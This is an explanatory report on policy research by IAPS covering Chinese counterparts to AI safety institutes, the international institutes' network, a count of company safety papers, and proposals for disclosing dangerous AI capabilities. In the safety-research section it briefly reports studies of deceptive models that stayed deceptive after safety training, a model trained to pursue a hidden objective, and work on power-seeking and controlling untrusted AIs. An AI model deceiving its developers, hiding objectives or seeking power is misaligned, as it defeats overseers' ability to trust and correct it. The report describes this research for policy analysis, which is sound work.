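China had no AI safety institute (AISI) in 2024, so foreign institutes had no obvious counterpart with which to discuss model testing. For *Chinese AISI Counterparts*, Guest and Elmgren (2024) searched public sources for the closest matches. They reviewed English-language work on Chinese AI governance, including reports by the consultancy Concordia AI. They then searched in Mandarin on Google and the Chinese search engine Sogou, combining "AI safety" with words for testing, standards and international cooperation, and repeated the search on Chinese government websites.

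To be included, an institution had to do at least one of the three kinds of work that Araujo and colleagues had identified, and if this was a sideline, there had to be more than one example of it. It also had to belong to the Chinese government or have close links to it, because Guest and Elmgren wanted institutions with influence on policy. This excluded most university groups and companies, including some that did serious safety research.

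They recommended five:

| Institution | What it is | What to discuss |
|---|---|---|
| China Academy for Information and Communications Technology (CAICT) | Think tank within the industry ministry | Model testing |
| Shanghai AI Lab | Government-backed research laboratory | Technical research, testing and international cooperation |
| TC260 | Committee of the national standards body | Safety standards |
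| Institute for AI International Governance | Policy institute at Tsinghua University | International cooperation |
| Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence (BAAI) | Government-backed laboratory that develops large models | International cooperation |

Some of the Chinese counterparts' work resembled that of the British and American institutes. Shanghai AI Lab had published a set of tests that covered AI help with biological, chemical and cyber weapons. BAAI had co-hosted a meeting of Chinese and Western scientists whose joint statement warned of "catastrophic or even existential risks". In September 2024 TC260 published a voluntary framework that discussed loss of human control over AI.

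Other work only looked similar to that of AI safety institutes. Mandarin uses one word, *ānquán*, for both safety and security, and Chinese officials who speak of "safe" AI have often meant AI that the state controls. BAAI's testing platform checked whether a model would help with cyberattacks or crimes, but also whether it "maliciously slanders the CCP" (the Chinese Communist Party). CAICT's platform tested for gender bias and violent content alongside "public order and morality". A foreign institute could easily agree to cooperate with either of them on "safety tests" and then find that the two sides had different tests in mind. This is probably the study's most useful lesson, and it is why Guest and Elmgren describe each institution's work in such detail.

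The requirement of government links could be awkward to apply, and Guest and Elmgren did not recommend two institutions that had them. Peng Cheng Lab had done some safety research, but its ties to the Chinese military made it unsuitable. The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) had the clearest power over Chinese AI companies and was the body most likely to stop an unsafe model from reaching the public, since companies needed its review before releasing a generative AI product. But it was also the country's main internet censor, and Guest and Elmgren advised against engaging with it, especially for exchanges involving technology with military uses. They also warned that some forms of engagement might do more harm than good even with the institutions they preferred.

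Matt Sheehan points out in *Who should the U.S. Talk to in China on AI?* that the United States cannot simply pick its Chinese counterparts, because China has its own preferences about who takes part. Sheehan, a China specialist whose work Guest and Elmgren had used in their search, also expected each country's domestic policies to matter more than any agreement between the two.

Those policies were quite different. *Bridging the Artificial Intelligence Governance Gap*, which IAPS lists among its publications, compares how the two countries govern general-purpose AI. It covers the focus of their domestic rules, the principles behind them and their approaches to international governance. Domestically, for example, the CAC's reviews were mandatory, while the US institute could test a company's model only if the company agreed.

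### Questions for the international network

Whether to include China was also a question for the International Network of AI Safety Institutes, which governments had agreed to create at the Seoul summit. Its first meeting was due in San Francisco on 20 and 21 November 2024, and much about it was still undecided. Sumaya Nur Adan, an IAPS fellow that year, worked on a set of proposals with two IAPS researchers. Adan, Guest and Araujo (2024), in *Key questions for the International Network of AI Safety Institutes*, recommended that it concentrate on three things:

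- **Standards.** Various AI companies had promised at the Seoul summit to publish safety policies, but there was little agreement on what such a policy should contain, so the institutes could work out which measures reduce risk and how to check that companies follow them.
- **Information.** Members could safely share testing software, definitions of an AI incident and lessons from setting up an institute. They would have to be more careful with details of a model's design, or with test results that affected national security.
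- **Evaluations.** Common methods would make tests easier to compare and save companies from repeating similar tests in several countries.

Adan and colleagues proposed three tiers of membership. Countries with established institutes would be core members with votes. Countries with newer efforts could join working groups as non-voting associate members, and companies, universities and others could be observers. China could be an associate member, or the network could invite individual Chinese scientists and institutions as observers. AI companies could contribute to some working groups, but Adan and colleagues advised against sharing unreleased models across the whole network, because a leak could expose trade secrets or dangerous capabilities. A small secretariat, probably with permanent British and American members and a few rotating ones, would coordinate the work.

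The meeting brought together institutes and offices from ten members: Australia, Canada, the European Commission, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, Britain and the United States. The International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Mission Statement* (2024) describes them as technical organisations and builds on what governments had agreed in Seoul. According to the European Office of Cyprus' *First meeting of the International Network of AI Safety Institutes*, the network's four priority areas included research and testing, and members were to share research findings and good testing practices.

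This is close to what Adan and colleagues had recommended on evaluations and information. But it is poor evidence that they influenced the meeting, because they had chosen their priorities from areas that governments had already agreed on in Seoul. Their more original proposals were the tiers and the secretariat, but the mission statement introduces all ten members without ranking them.

China did not take part. Observers wondered whether the organisers had wanted only like-minded partners, or whether Chinese officials had avoided creating an institute for fear it would not be invited. DigiChina's *What do we know about China's new AI safety institute?* does not settle the question, but treats the lack of a Chinese institute as at least part of the reason.

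### After 2024

Britain and the United States both dropped the word "safety" from their institutes' names in 2025. In February Britain renamed its body the AI Security Institute and directed it towards serious risks such as cyberattacks, weapons and crime, and away from bias and freedom of speech. In June the US Commerce Department turned its institute into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. The new centre was to make voluntary testing agreements with companies, assess risks to national security, study the AI systems of rival countries and oppose foreign regulation that it considered burdensome for American companies.

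By July 2026 the network had also changed its name to the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, according to the AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026). Its members met in Seoul that month, alongside a machine-learning conference, and completed their first guidance on good practice in evaluation.

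Araujo and colleagues were right to put testing at the centre of their account, since it survived all three changes of name, as did the reliance on voluntary cooperation in Britain and the United States. Their description of the institutes as "safety-focused" became less accurate, although the cyber and weapons risks they emphasised remained central under the label of security. They were also right that some governments would want institutes to promote innovation, but they had expected France to lead, and the clearest example was the United States, one of their original three.

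China launched an official counterpart to the AI safety institutes, the China AI Safety and Development Association, in February 2025, alongside the Paris AI summit, according to AI Frontiers' *Is China Serious About AI Safety?*. The association is a consortium of existing institutions, and in an August 2025 note to its *Chinese AI Safety Institute Counterparts*, IAPS wrote that the 2024 study had described most of them. That is a good result for the study, but less impressive than it may sound, because Guest and Elmgren had surveyed most of the obvious candidates and did not predict that China would combine several of them.

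Elmgren and Guest returned to the subject with Scott Singer in *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute* (2025), a paper for the Carnegie Endowment. The three called the association's creation a pivotal moment for China's governance of advanced AI, but saw substantial obstacles at home and growing tension abroad. That tension may help explain why China remained outside the international network. The lack of an institute can't have been the only thing keeping China out, because the network still had the same ten members in July 2026, almost a year and a half after China had acquired one.

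## Safety research at AI companies and advice to the US government

The safety institutes test models that companies have already built, but much of the research on how to build safer ones happens inside the companies. In *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies*, Delaney, Guest and Williams (2024) tried to find out which safety problems Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI were and were not working on. They wrote the study for IAPS to help governments and charities avoid wasting money on research that companies would do anyway.

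### Eighty papers

Delaney and colleagues collected papers from January 2022 to July 2024 on "safe AI development", which means developing AI systems that are unlikely to cause large-scale harm through misuse or accidents. They included a paper if one of the three companies had put it on its website or if the first author listed one of them as an affiliation. They read through the companies' websites and used a program to search for safety-related words in the titles of papers on a preprint server, where researchers post papers before journals review them. They found 80 papers.

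They chose eleven categories after reading earlier research agendas and consulting experts. They then put each paper in the one that best fitted its title and abstract, and used a language model to check their choices.

| Category | Aim | Papers | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enhancing human feedback | Train models on human preferences even when people struggle to judge the output | 31 | 39% |
| Mechanistic interpretability | Translate a model's inner workings into concepts people understand | 19 | 24% |
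| Robustness | Keep models reliable on unusual or hostile inputs | 10 | 13% |
| Safety evaluations | Test models for dangerous capabilities | 9 | 11% |
| Power-seeking tendencies | Measure and reduce any tendency of models to gain power | 3 | 4% |
| Honest AI | Make models report their beliefs and reasoning accurately | 3 | 4% |
| Safety by design | Find kinds of AI that are safer from the start | 2 | 3% |
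| Unlearning | Remove dangerous knowledge from a model | 2 | 3% |
| Model organisms of misalignment | Build simple models that misbehave, and try out remedies on them | 1 | 1% |
| Multi-agent safety | Prevent harm from interactions between AI systems | 0 | 0% |
| Controlling untrusted AIs | Limit the harm a model can do even if it works against its developer | 0 | 0% |

The four largest categories contain 69 of the 80 papers, or 86%.

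### Why companies prefer some problems

Delaney and colleagues considered three reasons a company might study a safety problem: to improve its reputation, to comply with regulation or to make its products more useful. All three apply strongly to training on human ratings. Researchers first developed it as a safety technique, but it also makes chatbots more helpful and less likely to offend people.

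Companies have little incentive to study model organisms. A deliberately deceptive model is no use as a product, and news of it could alarm the public or encourage regulation. It could also create legal trouble, because a company that has demonstrated a danger can't easily claim later that it didn't know about it. Companies also have less reason to work on multi-agent safety, because if several companies' systems cause an accident together, it may be unclear who is responsible. Research on safety by design looks for alternatives to deep learning, the method behind all of today's leading models, and is unlikely to improve a product soon.

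Delaney and colleagues expected companies to keep neglecting these three areas, but expected work on control, honesty, power-seeking and unlearning to grow somewhat.

This account is plausible, but company culture may matter more than it suggests. Anthropic wrote most of the interpretability papers, and Delaney and colleagues acknowledge that this might reflect Anthropic's particular values and history. (They give its share as 12 of 17 papers, although their total is 19. The 17 probably comes from an earlier version of the study, which omitted some papers because of a coding error.) They left values out of the analysis because it was unclear how a general concern about safety would lead a company to choose one topic over another.

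Companies have good reasons to develop safety evaluations, a popular research area, but they also have an incentive to make the evaluations easy to pass. Delaney and colleagues therefore wanted governments and philanthropists to support independent work on evaluations regardless of how much the companies did.

### How much can a count of papers show?

Companies keep some safety research private, and they have the most reason to when publication would help attackers or competitors. Robustness is a likely example, since a paper on resisting an attack may help attackers improve that attack. Delaney and colleagues used their analysis of incentives to adjust for this, but the analysis rests on their judgement and can't show how much research is unpublished.

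The search also missed some published work. Google DeepMind had a team for game theory and multi-agent research and had released Melting Pot, a set of tests for cooperation between AI systems. The search counted none of this work, for reasons such as a first author from outside the company or a title without the right keywords. Delaney and colleagues acknowledge that the count of zero for multi-agent safety is misleading.

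A count of papers also doesn't measure effort or quality. The study cites an experiment by Hubinger and colleagues in which models trained to deceive generally stayed deceptive after safety training. One result like that may be worth more than several minor papers on human feedback. A single sorting decision can also double the count in a category with one paper. The finding that companies concentrated on four areas would hold despite many sorting errors, but the order of the other seven areas might change.

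Delaney and Guest later argued for outside funding in an article titled *AI Companies' Safety Research Leaves Important Gaps. Governments and Philanthropists Should Fill Them*. The study itself is more cautious, since it did not assess which areas were promising, which might do harm or who was best placed to work on them. A shortage of company papers can mean that somebody else is funding the work or that the problem is very hard, and safety by design offers an example of each. The British government had already committed £59 million to one branch of it, AI with mathematical safety guarantees. In another branch, the theory of agency, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute had moved away from its own research because it doubted that results would come in time.

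Later work suggests that two of the gaps, model organisms and control, narrowed. In March 2025, Anthropic researchers published a model-organism experiment in which they trained a model to pursue a hidden objective and asked teams of auditors to find it. The study had noted that Anthropic pioneered this area and might continue the work despite its incentives. A month later, Google DeepMind published a safety plan that included monitoring and restricting models that might be misaligned, which seems to support the study's prediction about control. These examples do not show that either area now gets enough attention, and they do not address multi-agent safety or safety by design.

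### Who should hear first about a dangerous capability?

IAPS's *Coordinated Disclosure of Dual-Use Capabilities* (2024) proposes a procedure for deciding whom to tell when a company finds something alarming in its own AI model. A dual-use capability is something a model can do, such as finding software flaws, that serves both ordinary and seriously harmful ends. The paper draws on interviews with 66 experts from government, industry, universities and think tanks. Many of them complained, without being asked, that existing definitions of such capabilities were too vague.

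The idea comes from cybersecurity, where people who discover a flaw in a program often tell those who can fix it before they tell the public. For AI it would work like this:

1. A finder notices the capability. The finder may work for the developer, for a testing organisation it has hired or for a government, or may be an independent researcher.
2. The finder tells the developer, if it doesn't already know, and a coordinator, ideally an office in the US government.
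3. The coordinator judges how serious the report is and passes important ones to the agency that leads on that kind of risk.
4. The lead agency checks the evidence and works with other defenders, such as AI companies, cybersecurity teams or firms that make DNA to order.
5. The defenders prepare countermeasures before the capability becomes widely known.

In IAPS's main example, a company tests a model partway through training and discovers a leap in its ability to find and exploit flaws in critical infrastructure. The company reports this to the coordinator, which alerts the cybersecurity agency CISA, and CISA verifies the result. The government and the company can then use the model to find the flaws and get them repaired before an attacker has a comparable model.

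The procedure gains time only while attackers don't know about the capability or can't get a model that has it, so it would help much less if anyone can download the model or a thief has copied it.

The government would have to set up most of the system. IAPS wanted Congress to appoint the coordinator, strengthen reporting requirements and fund the US AI Safety Institute to involve more agencies in testing. The president or Congress would choose a lead agency for each type of risk. NIST or a private body would define common terms for the reports, so that companies and agencies meant the same thing by a "serious" capability.

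The vague definitions are an obstacle because companies that fear punishment for staying silent may report everything. For comparison, IAPS pointed to recent problems at the CyberTipline, the American service that collects reports of child sexual abuse material. The proposal also assumes that reliable tests for dangerous capabilities exist or soon will, and companies can't report a capability that the tests miss.

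Jam Kraprayoon, Joe O'Brien and Shaun Ee of IAPS proposed the idea to Congress in a memo, *An Early Warning System for AI-Powered Threats to National Security and Public Safety*, which the Federation of American Scientists published. Congress was a sensible audience because the next president can cancel a reporting system created by executive order, as happened soon afterward with Biden's AI order.

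In 2026 the United States seems to have only parts of such a channel. The US AI Safety Institute's successor can test models for dangerous capabilities, but only if companies agree. A California law that took effect in January 2026 requires developers of the largest models to report critical safety incidents to the state's emergency office. That requirement applies mainly after something has gone wrong, whereas IAPS wanted a warning as soon as somebody found a dangerous capability.

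### Reporting rules for large models

When a US agency drafts a rule or guideline, it often publishes a request for comment, which anyone can answer. IAPS lists three replies to such requests in 2024, and the one to BIS was closest to its disclosure proposal.

In September 2024, BIS proposed requiring AI developers and owners of large computing clusters to report to it every quarter. The rule would cover models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations and clusters capable of at least 10²⁰ operations per second, according to a summary by the law firm Akin Gump, *BIS Proposes Reporting Requirements for Large AI Models and Computing Clusters* (2024). Companies would also report their plans for the following six months.

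In IAPS's *Response to BIS RFC on Establishment of Reporting Requirements*, the institute made four main recommendations:

- Let individual employees and outsiders report voluntarily.
- Collect urgent reports between the quarterly ones.
- Bring in companies, civil society and others to develop reporting standards.
- Set rules for passing safety-critical information to other agencies.

IAPS added that BIS might itself become a clearing house for such information, which is the coordinator's job in the disclosure proposal.

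The case for urgent reports is that a company could train a reportable model between two quarterly reports. A cluster at the threshold of 10²⁰ operations per second would take just under 12 days to reach the model threshold of 10²⁶ operations, though real training takes longer because clusters do not run at full speed. BIS would know from the six-month plans that the training was coming, but not what the finished model would be able to do.

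The proposed rule lost much of its basis when President Trump revoked Biden's executive order on 20 January 2025. *BIS Proposes New Reporting Requirements for Advanced AI Models and Computing Clusters*, by the law firm Steptoe, traces the proposal mainly to that order and the Defense Production Act. The Act still gave the new government a possible legal basis, but BIS does not seem to have issued a final rule, so there was apparently no final text that could include IAPS's suggestions.

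### Guidance on misuse

In July 2024, the US AI Safety Institute asked for comments on the first draft of its voluntary guidance for developers, *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (NIST AI 800-1). The draft lists seven objectives, from anticipating misuse before training to being open about the risks.

In its comments on the draft, IAPS asked for six changes. It wanted the objectives to follow the order of a model's life, from assessment before training to analysis after an incident. It also wanted developers to test what a model can do with and without tools, such as software that lets it act on its own. The other requests were for a separate objective on responding to misuse, more detail on model theft, wider use of "red teams" that try to break a model's safeguards, and fuller advice on collecting and publishing information about misuse.

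The second draft, the U.S. AI Safety Institute's *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2025), partly does this. It keeps seven objectives but adds a diagram linking them to the stages of a model's life. Monitoring and response still share one objective, with a separate practice for each, and the advice on response includes assigning responsibilities and holding drills. The draft also recommends that developers test models on their own and inside larger systems.

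Of the three cases, these similarities are the best sign that an agency might have listened to IAPS, but they are weak evidence. According to NIST's *Updated Guidelines for Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models*, more than 70 experts commented on the first draft. The changes NIST highlights include new appendices on evaluation methods and on cyber, chemical and biological risks, and more guidance for open models, none of which is clearly an IAPS request. The Center for AI Policy's *Comment on AISI's Second Draft* (2025) also welcomes the added detail on the AI lifecycle as matching its earlier feedback, and The AI Alliance wrote that NIST had adopted many of its recommendations. The Center for Data Innovation's *Comments to AISI on Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2024) had asked for a way to report incidents after release, and the second draft includes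 a practice for such reporting.

NIST released the second draft on 15 January 2025, five days before the change of administration, and took comments until March. It was still a draft in August 2025, according to an update to *New NIST Guide Addresses Misuse Risks of Dual-Use AI Models* (Werner, 2024). The new administration had not dropped the guidance by then.

### AI in the defence industry

The Defense Department asked in May 2024 how it could help its suppliers adopt AI. IAPS's *Response to the DOD RFI on Defense Industrial Base Adoption* mostly made proposals for testing. It proposed that three senior officials jointly lead a team to oversee testing of the most capable models the department acquired through its suppliers. The team would set common standards for robustness, security and transparency, and direct research money to testing tools that industry neglected.

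IAPS also wanted the department to work with the US AI Safety Institute. The institute would hear about serious weaknesses found in tests and take part in some government decisions about whether to disclose a software flaw or keep it secret.

The Department of Defense drew on 48 submissions for its roadmap, *Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Defense*, which it completed under the Trump administration. The roadmap recommends more domestic chip production, AI training for workers, standards for sharing data and faster purchasing. It mentions safe and secure adoption as a priority but does not include IAPS's testing team or a role for the safety institute.

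The change of administration may have contributed to this, since the roadmap cites Trump's order on removing barriers to American AI leadership. But the original question was also about obstacles to adoption, and the responses the department summarised were mostly about data, skills, suppliers and purchasing. IAPS had answered a somewhat different question, about how to make sure the AI worked safely once the department had bought it.

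### Did policymakers listen?

The three replies and the memo are public, but they are poor evidence of access to government, because anyone can answer a request for comment. Christopher Covino made a few more attempts to advise the government during his fellowship, including recommendations on the Secure AI Act and for a Homeland Security board on AI safety. IAPS kept filing comments under the new administration. In March 2025 it sent the White House its *Response to OSTP RFI on AI Action Plan* (2025), which was about building trust in American AI, denying advantages to adversaries and preparing for change.

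The interviews for the disclosure proposal are better evidence of contact, since they included staff from various governments, but they don't show that those staff adopted IAPS's ideas. If anything, the documented influence was on IAPS, which revised its plan as the interviews went on and made final recommendations that differed substantially from its early ones.

Private briefings could have mattered more than any of this. IAPS promised them at its launch, but that promise doesn't show whether they took place, which officials received them or what decisions they affected. Jenny Marron's government experience may have helped IAPS reach officials, but IAPS had it only from October 2024.
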